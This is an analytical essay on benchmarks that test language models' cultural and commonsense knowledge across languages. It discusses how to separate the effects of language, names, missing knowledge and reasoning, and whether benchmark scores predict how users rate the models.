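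| The country whose practices fill a fixed template | The form of the question | Culture | Harder content for some countries |
| Whether the prompt states the local practice | The question and the language | Missing knowledge | A hint that gives away the answer |

### The same questions in 131 languages

*Global PIQA* has local items, which differ between languages, and shared questions, which are the same in every language. More than 350 contributors from over 65 countries worked on it in 146 groups, and the organisers offered them co-authorship rather than pay. 128 of the groups drafted all their local items by hand. One group spent a month adapting sentences that family and friends had said, and another read its items aloud to parents and grandparents to check that they sounded natural.

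The organisers removed local items that looked trivially easy in English translation, which left about 29,100. From these they chose 100 for each of the 136 language varieties, taking culturally specific ones first. The official set is therefore more culturally specific than the full collection the contributors wrote.

For the shared set, two native English speakers wrote 109 questions about objects, space, time and counting. Gemini models translated these into 131 language varieties, and native speakers corrected the translations. Six questions were ambiguous in English or in translation, so the organisers dropped them from every language, which left 103. One of the dropped questions was about whether sugar melts or dissolves. At least 25 varieties use the same verb for both, so their speakers couldn't tell the right answer from the wrong one.

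Even questions about the physical world depend on which words a language has. Urhobo, a Nigerian language, has colour words only for red, white and black, so its contributor borrowed "blue" and "yellow". Ekpeye, also from Nigeria, has no terms for north, south, east and west, so its version lacks two more questions.

The strongest commercial models average over 90% on both the shared questions and the local items. These models date from early 2026, so current ones may well do better. The best open model in the study, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, averages 82.4% on the shared questions and 84.9% on the local items. On the shared questions, it scores 88.1% in European languages and 60.5% in sub-Saharan African languages. These questions describe the same situations in every language, so the gap can't come from unfamiliar customs, and most of it must come from the languages.

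The corrections to Gemini's translations support this. Native speakers changed 25 characters per question on average, but 274 in Ekpeye, 209 in Idoma and 132 in Urhobo, the three highest figures. These are also three of the four languages in which no model reached 80% on the shared questions. Other models probably can't read a language that Gemini can't write, since they all depend on how much text exists in it.

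### Correcting for guesses

The gap between a model's scores on shared questions and local items doesn't reliably show how much of its trouble is cultural, because the two sets can have different numbers of answer options. In Lingala, a language of the two Congos, the best score is 92% on the shared questions and 72% on the local items. The makers take this as a sign that models know less about the culture than about the language. But the shared questions have four options and the local items have two, so guessing alone earns 25% on the shared questions and 50% on the local items.

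The rescaling that sets chance to 0 and a perfect score to 1 removes this difference. If *c* is the chance level, it gives the share *k* of items that a model knows:

*k* = (score − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*)

For Lingala this gives (92 − 25) ÷ 75, or about 89%, on the shared questions and (72 − 50) ÷ 50, or 44%, on the local items. The gap is more than twice as large as it looked. The same correction for the other languages in which the best model scored below 80% on either set gives:

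| Language | Shared questions | Corrected | Local items | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ekpeye | 33% | 11% | 65% | 30% |
| Idoma | 37% | 16% | 75% | 50% |
| Isoko | 60% | 47% | 96% | 92% |
| Urhobo | 66% | 55% | 89% | 78% |
| Lingala | 92% | 89% | 72% | 44% |
| Plateau Malagasy | 95% | 93% | 76% | 52% |
| Zarma | – | – | 79% | 58% |
| Sundanese | – | – | 70% | 40% |
| Meitei | – | – | 63% | 26% |
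| Burushaski | – | – | 59% | 18% |

The correction for guessing assumes that a model either knows an answer or picks at random. A model that can rule out two of the four options will guess right half the time, so the formula overestimates how much it knows.

The scores are also imprecise. With *n* items, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(score × (1 − score) ÷ *n*)

A score of 70% on 100 items has a margin of error of about nine points either way. Correcting for guessing on a two-option test doubles the differences between scores and also doubles this margin, to about 18 points. Lingala's corrected gap of 45 points has a margin of about 19, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Ekpeye's corrected scores differ by 19 points with a margin of about 22, so the two sets of questions could be equally hard for models. The best model's corrected score of 11% on the shared questions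 in Ekpeye has a margin of 12 points, so it may have been guessing.

Each figure is also the highest score any model achieved on that set, so the two figures for a language may come from different models. With dozens of models and only 100 items, the highest score is probably inflated by luck.

Local items can also differ from shared questions in difficulty. In Isoko, the best model answers 92% of the local items correctly but only 47% of the shared questions. A model could not know a community's customs that well through a language it only half understands, so the local items must be easier for some other reason. Perhaps their wrong answers are easy to spot. Local items in other languages could be harder, which may partly explain the low Lingala score.

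Contributors also corrected the English translations of the local items for 126 of the 136 varieties, so a tester could give a model the Lingala items in English. If its score rose from 72% to about 90%, the problem would be the language. If the score stayed the same, the likely causes would be missing knowledge or faulty items.

### One scenario in two languages

Elsetohy, Hadhoud and colleagues (2026) built this comparison into their benchmark, *Macaron*. They wrote 100 question templates with blanks, such as one about what clothes to pack for a visit to a given place in a given month. Each template has labels for the type of reasoning and the area of culture it involves. Two people from each of 20 countries filled the blanks with local content in English, added one right answer and three wrong ones from the same culture, and translated the item into their own language. For each of the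 1,977 items, the researchers also derived a true statement and a false one in both languages, bringing the total to 11,862 questions.

Three other local people answered the translated version of every item. All three picked the same answer on 90.9% of items, on average. If they made mistakes independently, a local person would presumably score around 97%.

The 21 models fall into three groups. The thinking models in the table write out their reasoning before they answer:

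| Models | English, four options | Local language, four options | Both statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 commercial, thinking | 82.4% | 81.1% | 62.1% |
| 6 commercial, standard | 78.1% | 75.8% | 48.4% |
| 12 open | 60.4% | 53.6% | 18.2% |

Because the content is the same in both columns, the gap between the English and local-language scores is a fairly clean measure of how much the language itself lowers a score. The gap is about one point for the strongest group and seven for the open models, and some small models lose more than ten. The largest gaps are in Amharic, Yoruba, Zulu and the Arabic dialects. Language therefore explains very few of the strongest models' errors. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, scored 89.5% in English and 89.1% in the local languages.

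The last column shows that some of the other scores mean little. Random guessing gets both statements right 25% of the time. The open models got both right 18.2% of the time, although they judged about 57% of single statements correctly. They probably tend to give the same answer, such as "true", to both statements, which always gets one right and one wrong.

Lin, Lyu and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *CulturALL* when they compared languages. Their benchmark has 2,610 tasks in 14 languages, each set in a realistic situation. One Chinese question about flowers in late August requires working out which festival is coming and what different flowers symbolise. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search scored 44.5% on the original tasks and 36.4% on English translations.

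The likely reason is that a question's language also indicates where the question is set. Lin and colleagues told writers not to give explicit hints, so a question about a late August festival has one obvious setting in Chinese but many possible ones in English. Elsetohy and colleagues' templates usually name the country, so translating them into English loses less of this information. GPT-4o made the English versions of the *CulturALL* tasks, so its mistakes may explain some of the drop.

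Shen and colleagues found that whether 2023 models did better in English or the local language depended on the task. They asked the same 125 questions about each of five countries, in English and in the country's main language, and most models did better in English. GPT-3.5 averaged 69% in English and 42% in Hindi. In another task, models had to fill in the missing country in a sentence, such as one about who celebrates Nowruz, and GPT-4 did better in the local language. For Kenya, it scored 45% in English and 61% in Swahili.

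The language of a question can hint at which country it is about. Researchers measured this by giving models statements that are true everywhere, such as that accidents can happen to anyone, and asking which of five countries each was most likely to be true in. In English, GPT-4 chose the United States 59% of the time and China 20%. In Chinese, it chose China 73% of the time. A gain from asking in the local language may therefore mean that the model knows more in that language, or only that it has guessed which country the question is about. Naming the country in both versions would remove the hint.

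### The same sum with other names

Unfamiliar names in a story might lower a model's score even when it knows the language and needs no local knowledge. Shen and colleagues tested something similar by adding a country to general facts, for example asking whether it is true in India that water freezes when cooled. GPT-4 accepted 87% or 88% of these facts for every country. A small Llama 2 model accepted 43% for the United States and 26% to 32% for the other four countries.

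Arithmetic is a better test because nobody disputes the answer. GSM8K is a popular set of English word problems for schoolchildren, mostly about people with American names who spend dollars. *Lost in Cultural Translation* (Karim, Karim and colleagues, 2025) replaced the names, foods, places and family terms in 1,198 of these problems with ones from Haiti, Moldova, Pakistan, Somalia, Suriname or the Solomon Islands. The numbers and the English stayed the same. Each of 14 models answered every problem three times, and a problem counted as right only if all three answers were correct. Scores fell by between 0.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 5.9% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

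Tomar, Sahoo and colleagues (2025) did much the same in *Mathematics Isn't Culture-Free*, testing six open models on versions for India, China, Japan and Korea and on a mixed African version. The same small Llama model lost 13 points on the African version, averaged over five prompting methods. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 lost almost nothing and did slightly better on the Chinese version than on the American one.

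Both studies used McNemar's test, which suits paired questions like these. It ignores problems that a model gets right in both versions or wrong in both, and compares the number it gets right only in the original, *b*, with the number it gets right only in the adapted version, *c*. If the details make no difference, *b* and *c* should be about equal. A difference usually counts as significant if (*b* − *c*)² ÷ (*b* + *c*) exceeds 3.84. Suppose that *b* is 60 and *c* is 20 out of 1,198 problems. The score falls by only 3.3 points, but the statistic is 1,600 ÷ 80 = 20, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

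A significant drop in score still doesn't prove that culture is the cause, because the adapted problems can contain mistakes that might confuse a Pakistani reader too. One example published by Karim and colleagues replaces chocolate bars with *sai bhaji*, and two Pakistani women sell three and a half and four and a half boxes of it door to door, 64 pieces in all. The answer is still eight to a box, but sai bhaji is a dish of spinach and lentils, which nobody counts in pieces. They also report that models often failed when "wife" became *jija*, but a jija is a sister's husband, so the swap changed who was in the story.

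Models may also have memorised GSM8K, which has been online since 2021, so any change to its wording takes a model away from text it may have seen. To test for this, researchers need to compare the effect of new names with that of a change unrelated to culture. *MGSM-Pro* (Xu, Uemura and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison in nine languages, including Swahili, Igbo and Twi. Native speakers supplied local names, so Carla became Zainabu in the Swahili version. Other versions had different numbers or an added irrelevant sentence.

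| Model | Original | New names and an irrelevant sentence | New numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 90.2% | 88.4% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5 | 81.5% | 79.5% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.5% | 76.3% | 65.9% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 71.6% | 67.0% | 59.2% |

Changing only the names made little difference to these models' scores, and adding an irrelevant sentence as well lowered them by only two to five points. Changing the numbers lowered GPT-4.1's score by about 14 points on average, and by 15 in English, where neither the language nor the culture changed. Either the model had memorized some of the original answers or the new sums were harder. Either way, a drop of a few points after a change of names looks small compared with the drops other changes can cause.

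Abo Mokh, Lynn and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems*, compare names with language in a single design. Professional translators put 250 of the GSM8K problems into Modern Standard Arabic, the written form that Arab countries share, and into five spoken dialects. The researchers then made a localised copy of each version. An egg farmer called Lloyd in Toulouse who charges dollars became Metwally in Cairo, who charges pounds. They tested 11 models, five of which are in the table:

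| Model | Translated, average | Localised, average | Standard Arabic, translated | Moroccan, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas-Chat, 2 billion parameters | 25.1% | 19.9% | 28.8% | 24.4% |
| Jais 2, 8 billion | 65.7% | 60.7% | 68.8% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 65.8% | 63.8% | 75.6% | 38.8% |
| Gemma 4, 26 billion | 85.8% | 85.6% | 85.6% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.1% | 89.7% | 90.0% | 84.4% |
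| All 11 models | 65.5% | 63.4% | 70.0% | 55.3% |

Localising names and other details lowered scores by two points on average, while moving from Standard Arabic to Moroccan Arabic lowered them by almost 15. GPT-5.4 lost nothing from localisation but still did worse in Moroccan Arabic. In this test at least, changing the language affected scores far more than localising the details.

Names may not account for all of the two-point drop. Localising also replaced Western digits such as 252 with Arabic-Indic ones such as ٢٥٢ everywhere except in Moroccan, because Moroccans use Western digits. Moroccan scores fell by half a point, the smallest drop. Standard Arabic scores fell by 3.3 points, tied with Egyptian for the largest drop, even though the published Standard Arabic example keeps Toulouse and the dollars and changes only the name and the digits. This suggests that digits caused part of the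 drop, but when the researchers changed one kind of detail at a time, each change had only a slight effect.

These experiments don't measure the effect of missing cultural knowledge, because every problem can be solved without any, like the item in which ngarambét is just a name for something that gets rid of wild grass. But if a strong model can do sums about Metwally as well as sums about Lloyd, unfamiliar names are probably not why it fails a locally written item.

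### Knowing a norm and using it

That leaves missing knowledge and poor reasoning, which are the hardest to separate. *CultureForest* tries to separate them with 5,378 questions in English about 53 countries and regions. Each question depends on three norms from the Cultural Atlas, a website of expert-checked descriptions of everyday customs. GPT-4.1 wrote the questions, and people checked samples of them.

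In one question, a young Afghan man sees his female cousin at a family engagement party and wants to greet her. The norms are to use the right hand, not to touch people of the opposite sex in front of others one doesn't know well, and never to wink at them. The wrong options have him offer his left hand, touch her shoulder or wink. In the correct option, he puts his right hand on his chest and greets her from a polite distance. A model has to apply all three norms to rule out the wrong options.

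Each question comes in three formats. In the easy format, the model picks the best of the four options. In the medium one, it judges each option separately as appropriate or not, and must get all four right. In the hard one, it writes its own advice, and a small model trained for this rates how well the advice follows the norms, on a scale from −100 to 100.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
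| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 50.6% | 57.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 53.3% | 51.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.6% | 52.2% | 56.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94.0% | 25.0% | 50.7 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 82.3% | 3.5% | 35.0 |

The makers conclude that models are good at comparing options but poor at judging them one at a time. The scoring exaggerates the difference, because a model must judge all four options correctly to get credit. A model that judges each option correctly 85% of the time, with independent errors, gets all four right 0.85⁴ = 52% of the time, about what GPT-5.2 scored. Random guessing would get all four right 6% of the time, so Mistral's 3.5% suggests that it approved or rejected nearly everything.

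The easy format may also reward caution more than knowledge. The correct greeting for the cousin is the most reserved of the four options, so someone who knew nothing about Afghanistan might choose it to be safe. When models wrote their own advice, it openly broke a norm at most 1.5% of the time, but it was too vague to count as following one 26% to 56% of the time, depending on the model and how strict the norm was.

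To separate knowledge from reasoning, the makers tested each model on every norm and its opposite, and counted the model as knowing the norm only if it called the norm true and the opposite false. On the medium format, models did better on questions for which they knew at least two of the three norms. But GPT-5.2 had the highest accuracy of the leading models although it knew the fewest norms. When the makers put all three norms in the prompt, every model improved by a fairly similar amount and their ranking stayed roughly the same. They conclude that models are now limited more by how they use cultural knowledge than by how much they have.

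That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't quite establish it. A model that knows two of the three norms counts as having the knowledge, but if the one it lacks is the ban on winking, it may approve of the wink. The analysis then counts an error caused by missing knowledge as a failure of reasoning. A cleaner comparison would use only questions for which the model knows all three norms.

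The results for thinking models don't fit the conclusion well either. If the main problem were reasoning, giving a model time to reason should help a lot, but Claude Sonnet 4 scored 52.8% on the medium format without thinking and 49.3% with it. The makers suggest that thinking helps little because these questions may depend more on recall.

A model can also answer correctly without knowing the local norm. One question has a foreign businessperson in Nepal ask for a lower price after the senior manager has formally confirmed the contract. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly judged this inappropriate, although it had failed the check on the Nepali norm, because reopening a finished deal is bad manners almost everywhere. For this question, *g* in the single-item formula, the probability of a right answer without the local knowledge, is therefore well above chance.

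Elsetohy and colleagues compare types of reasoning while keeping the form of the question fixed. Of their 21 models, 20 scored lowest on mathematical questions, and the five hardest templates all require counting how many things fit a description. In one, the model is given four gifts and must count how many are suitable for a friend's wedding in a given country. Models averaged 37.5% on this template, compared with 25% for guessing.

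Counting to four is very unlikely to be the difficulty. Suppose that two of the four gifts are suitable and that a model judges each one correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. It will judge all four correctly only 41% of the time, though mistakes that cancel out raise the share of correct counts to about 51%. A model with perfect arithmetic would therefore score poorly on "mathematical reasoning" because the question needs four pieces of local knowledge instead of one. As the researchers acknowledge, an error in either the facts or the counting can make the answer wrong, so the template distinguishes types of question without identifying why a model failed.

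Lin and colleagues varied the knowledge and the reasoning available to a model on the same tasks:

| Model | Setting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Full reasoning, web search | 44.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Full reasoning, no search | 37.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Minimal reasoning, web search | 39.3% |
| GPT-5 | High reasoning, no search | 37.6% |
| GPT-5 | Low reasoning, no search | 37.2% |
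| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | Reasoning, web search | 22.5% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | Reasoning, no search | 23.7% |

Web search should mostly help with missing facts, and it raised Gemini's score by almost seven points. More reasoning raised Gemini's score by about five points but did almost nothing for GPT-5. Qwen gained nothing from search, perhaps because it wasn't good at finding or using the right pages. Because a model can lack a fact and still fail to look it up, the gain from search is a lower limit on how much missing knowledge matters.

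The low scores are weak evidence of how well models handle everyday life, because the makers selected tasks for difficulty. If at least two of three older models solved a draft, a writer tried to make it harder, for example by replacing Hong Kong with one of its less famous hiking trails. The makers also left out every task that all 15 model settings solved. If those steps had removed 1,000 ordinary tasks that every model can do, putting them back would raise Gemini's 44% to about 60%. Replacing a well-known place with an obscure one also makes a task less a test of common sense, which is supposed to be what nearly everyone in a community knows.

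### Working out the cause of one score

No model scored above 70% on *Global PIQA*'s Sundanese items, and there is no Sundanese score for the shared questions to compare this with. A tester who wanted to know the cause could run the same 100 items four times, in Sundanese and in English, with and without a sentence that states the relevant practice. The sentence has to describe the practice without giving the answer, so for the weeding item it would say when farmers weed but not when the son should come. The results might look like this invented example:

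| | Practice not stated | Practice stated |
|---|---|---|
| Sundanese | 70% | 80% |
| English | 76% | 94% |

Switching from Sundanese to English adds 6 points when the practice isn't stated and 14 points when it is. Stating the practice adds 10 points in Sundanese and 18 in English. There is no single correct way to divide the gain between language and culture, because some items need both. A model that can't follow the Sundanese and doesn't know the practice fails such an item unless the tester both switches it to English and states the practice.

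The 6-point difference may also be due to chance. If the model got 14 items right only in English and 8 only in Sundanese, McNemar's statistic would be 36 ÷ 22, or 1.6, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The tester would need several hundred items to measure a language effect of that size reliably. The model still gets six items wrong in English when the practice is stated. The tester can read these one by one with a Sundanese speaker, who can tell whether the model reasoned badly or the item is faulty.

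## Do better scores predict better behaviour in use?

Knowing why a model fails a test is useful only if the test relates to how the model behaves elsewhere. A test has criterion validity to the extent that its scores predict an outcome people care about outside the test. A driving theory test has it if people who score higher later have fewer accidents. For a locally written commonsense test, the obvious outcome is how well a model helps the people whose daily life the items describe. That is expensive to measure, so researchers have mostly used substitutes, such as scores on other tests or votes from people who compare chatbots.

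### Four benchmarks and eight further tasks

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) ran 23 open-weight (downloadable) models on four English commonsense benchmarks: WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Social IQA and PIQA. The models date from 2022 to 2024, come from six families, including Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, and have between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. Gevers and Daelemans also tested each model on a reworked version of every benchmark, in which researchers had either removed or rephrased faulty items.

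The outcomes were eight tasks that depend on unstated background knowledge. False Beliefs requires a model to keep track of what a character wrongly believes, and TRIP covers the conditions and consequences of physical actions. The other six cover sarcasm, speakers' emotions, indirect requests, two kinds of implied meaning, and time in conversations.

Three of the four reworked benchmarks ranked the models much as the originals did. This isn't surprising, since two of those three keep a subset of the original items. The exception was WinoWhat, a rephrased WinoGrande, which predicted worse. Its rank correlation with False Beliefs was 0.35, compared with 0.88 for WinoGrande. Repairing a benchmark may improve its items, but here it didn't make the scores better at predicting anything else.

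Even the original benchmarks predicted little beyond False Beliefs and TRIP. A model's rank shifted by about six places on average between a benchmark and a task, compared with the 7.7 places expected among 23 models if the two rankings were unrelated. The top three models on a benchmark and the top three on a task typically had about one model in common.

Some of the remaining agreement could simply reflect model size. A partial correlation removes the part that a third variable explains. With model size as the only control, the formula is:

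partial correlation = (*r*₁ − *r*₂*r*₃) ÷ √((1 − *r*₂²)(1 − *r*₃²))

Here *r*₁ is the correlation between benchmark and task, *r*₂ between benchmark and size, and *r*₃ between task and size. Suppose *r*₁ is 0.7 and the other two are 0.8. The partial correlation is then 0.06 ÷ 0.36, or about 0.17, so the strong relationship between benchmark and task almost disappears after controlling for size.

Gevers and Daelemans controlled for size, model family and scores on three tests of other abilities (grammar, mathematics and logic, and graduate-level science). No partial correlation remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. This is weaker evidence against the benchmarks than it seems, because the study had few models (23) and many controls. Even before the correction, a true partial correlation would have to be about 0.65 for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting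 it. Some estimated partial correlations were still large, especially the one between HellaSwag and TRIP.

They also checked whether commonsense scores help predict the results of models from a new family. They fitted an equation to five of the six families, predicted the result of each model in the sixth, and repeated this, leaving out each family in turn. One version of the equation used only size and the control tests, and another added the commonsense scores. They measured accuracy with a form of R² that is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than giving every model the average score, and negative for worse ones.

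For TRIP, adding the commonsense scores raised R² from 0.04 to 0.45. For False Beliefs, R² rose from −0.28 with the controls alone to 0.48, although more than a third of that gain only brought it up to zero. Presupposition, one of the tasks on implied meaning, reached 0.24. For sarcasm and speakers' emotions, every version predicted less accurately than the average would have.

Some of these failures may be due to the tasks themselves. The test of speakers' emotions has only 31 items, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 18 points, and benchmarks can't predict that random error. But the other task on implied meaning has about 121 items, and some of its correlations with the benchmarks were significantly negative, which is harder to explain by its size.

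The benchmarks' labels also didn't reliably indicate which tasks their scores would predict. Social IQA should predict social tasks best, and PIQA physical ones, but overall, matching pairs of benchmark and task correlated less strongly than pairs that didn't match. Local tests may have the same problem, in which case a high score on items about relations with neighbours wouldn't show that a model gives good advice about neighbours.

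### Test scores and users' votes

All eight tasks are themselves multiple-choice tests in English, and none involves a person using a model for a practical purpose. User votes are closer to real use. On Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, visitors type a request, read replies from two unnamed models and pick the better one. The site uses these votes to rank the models.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, surveyed 2,024 papers on benchmarks in languages other than English. Later papers cite them for the finding that localised tests agree better with human preferences than translated ones. That finding comes from a separate comparison of 30 models, and from only one language within it. These are some of the rank correlations between the models' scores in Chinese and their standing with voters:

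| Test in Chinese | Origin | Correlation with votes |
|---|---|---|
| MGSM (maths word problems) | Translated | 0.86 |
| ARC (science questions) | Translated by machine | 0.82 |
| CMMLU (exam questions) | Chinese exams | 0.68 |
| MMLU (exam-style questions) | Translated by people | 0.49 |
| MMLU (exam-style questions) | Translated by machine | 0.47 |

CMMLU did better than either translation of MMLU, its closest counterpart. But two translated tests did better than CMMLU, so a test's subject seems to matter at least as much as where it comes from. Wu and colleagues also included a machine-translated version of HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark. Its correlation was between 0.68 and 0.81 in French, German, Spanish and Russian, but they had no locally written commonsense test to compare it with.

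The figures are also rough because they are based on 30 models. The 95% range is about 0.43 to 0.84 for CMMLU and 0.14 to 0.71 for the machine-translated MMLU. A Korean comparison that Lillepalu and Alumäe (2025) cite in *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* also gives a higher figure for Korean questions (0.94) than for a translated MMLU (0.86). However, *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages* (2024) concludes that translated benchmarks can be a reliable proxy for human preference.

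Thellmann and colleagues object that this kind of comparison doesn't control for general model strength. A strong model will score well on CMMLU and also please its users, regardless of what it knows about China. Their own Nordic and Baltic study therefore measured incremental validity.

The objection is right about the 0.68, but it is weaker against the comparison between tests. The same 30 models were tested on CMMLU and both versions of MMLU, so general strength should raise all three correlations and can't explain the gap by itself. But CMMLU could still measure general strength better than a clumsily translated MMLU does, and then its advantage would be weak evidence about local knowledge.

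One way to control for model strength is to compare only models that are about equally strong. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, did this with three large open models, each in a version that reasons at length before answering and a version that doesn't. Scores on INCLUDE, a set of exam questions from many countries in their original languages, correlated at −0.26 with LMArena ratings and 0.83 with scores on an English knowledge test. This suggests that a test can be local in origin and still mostly measure general knowledge. But with only six models, the true correlation with LMArena ratings could be zero or moderately positive.

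### Ratings by Basque and Estonian speakers

LMArena's voters come from anywhere, and their requests may have nothing to do with where they live. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) instead collected 12,890 comparisons from about 1,680 Basque speakers over 14 days. Participants typed their own requests and compared pairs of replies from 21 chatbots, judging the content and the quality of the Basque separately. The chatbots' average scores on Basque benchmarks had a rank correlation of more than 0.80 with the users' preferences, and the relationship was strongest for tests written in Basque.

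Those tests cover knowledge and language proficiency. The two commonsense tests, XStoryCloze and PIQA, were translations. Of the 21 chatbots, 18 were versions of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model with different training, so size can't explain the result. Exposure to Basque could, because a model trained on a lot of Basque text would do better on any Basque test and also write better replies.

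The published scores allow a rough check. The table gives rank correlations with users' overall preferences, first for the 19 chatbots with scores on every test, and then for the 13 small ones whose training included a large collection of Basque text:

| Test | Origin | 19 chatbots | 13 trained on the Basque collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| EusExams | Written in Basque | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| EusTrivia | Written in Basque | 0.85 | 0.53 |
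| XStoryCloze | Translated | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| PIQA | Translated | 0.70 | 0.05 |

Much of the agreement disappears in the last column, so a good part of it came from the difference between models trained on plenty of Basque and models that weren't. Agreement falls less for the tests written in Basque. But with 13 models, a correlation below about 0.56 could easily be due to chance, and the Basque tests differ from the translated ones in subject as well as origin.

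Models with higher test scores did not always rank higher with users. A model trained on the Basque collection but not on example instructions came within two points of the best small model's average test score, yet users ranked it last of the 13. Among the top models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o on every Basque test given to both, but users preferred GPT-4o.

Lillepalu and Alumäe compared 12 models in Estonian. Scores on Estonian school exams had a correlation of 0.86 with people's ratings of the models' answers, against 0.48 for correcting grammar and 0.44 for summarising news. The study had no commonsense test and did not control for the models' general ability. The ratings weren't very local either, since 47 of the 57 questions put to the models were translated from an English set.

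### What a proper test would look like

None of these studies measures whether a locally written commonsense score predicts how well a model serves the community that wrote the test. Indonesia would be a good place to test this because COPAL-ID and the Indonesian translation of COPA have the same format, so a difference in what they predict would be easier to attribute to their content. The strongest models already score high on COPAL-ID, so local writers would need to add harder items, or the scores would be too similar to predict anything.

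The study would need roughly 50 to 55 models, more than any study above used, to detect a partial correlation of 0.4 four times out of five. The models should come from many families and include pairs that differ only in whether they had extra training on Indonesian text.

A study could measure behaviour in use by asking people in Jakarta to bring requests from their own week, such as what to take to a neighbour's ceremony or how to word a message to a child's teacher. They would compare anonymous replies, as the Basque speakers did. A second group of local people would then mark any advice that would go wrong in practice, because users can like a fluent reply that is wrong. The test's writers shouldn't be in either group.

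Replacing human raters with a language model would be risky. Lillepalu and Alumäe found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratings correlated at 0.94 with those of Estonian raters. But in *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), a study of AI-generated stories in five African communities, the Xichangana representatives gave the stories 24.5 on average, while the model judges' scores were 35 to 45 points higher. For Kikuyu stories, two of the model judges scored too low.

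The controls would be model size, a general English test, Indonesian reading comprehension and the amount of instruction training, which mattered a lot to the Basque users. The researchers would first predict the outcome from these controls and the translated COPA score, then add the local score and check whether this improves predictions for model families left out of the fit.

Users in a second country, say Egypt, should rate the same models on their own requests. If the Indonesian score reflects local knowledge, it should predict the Indonesian ratings better than the Egyptian ones, and a score on Egyptian items should predict the Egyptian ratings better. The wedding letters study used the same crossed design, but with readers' memories instead of models' scores.

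It would count against local tests if adding their scores to translated-test scores didn't improve predictions of ratings, even for requests that depend on local customs, and if the local scores predicted Egyptian ratings as well as Indonesian ones. This would be convincing only if two random halves of the raters ranked the models similarly, since unreliable ratings make every test look useless. The estimate would also have to be precise enough to rule out a worthwhile gain, and a non-significant result from 20 models wouldn't do that.
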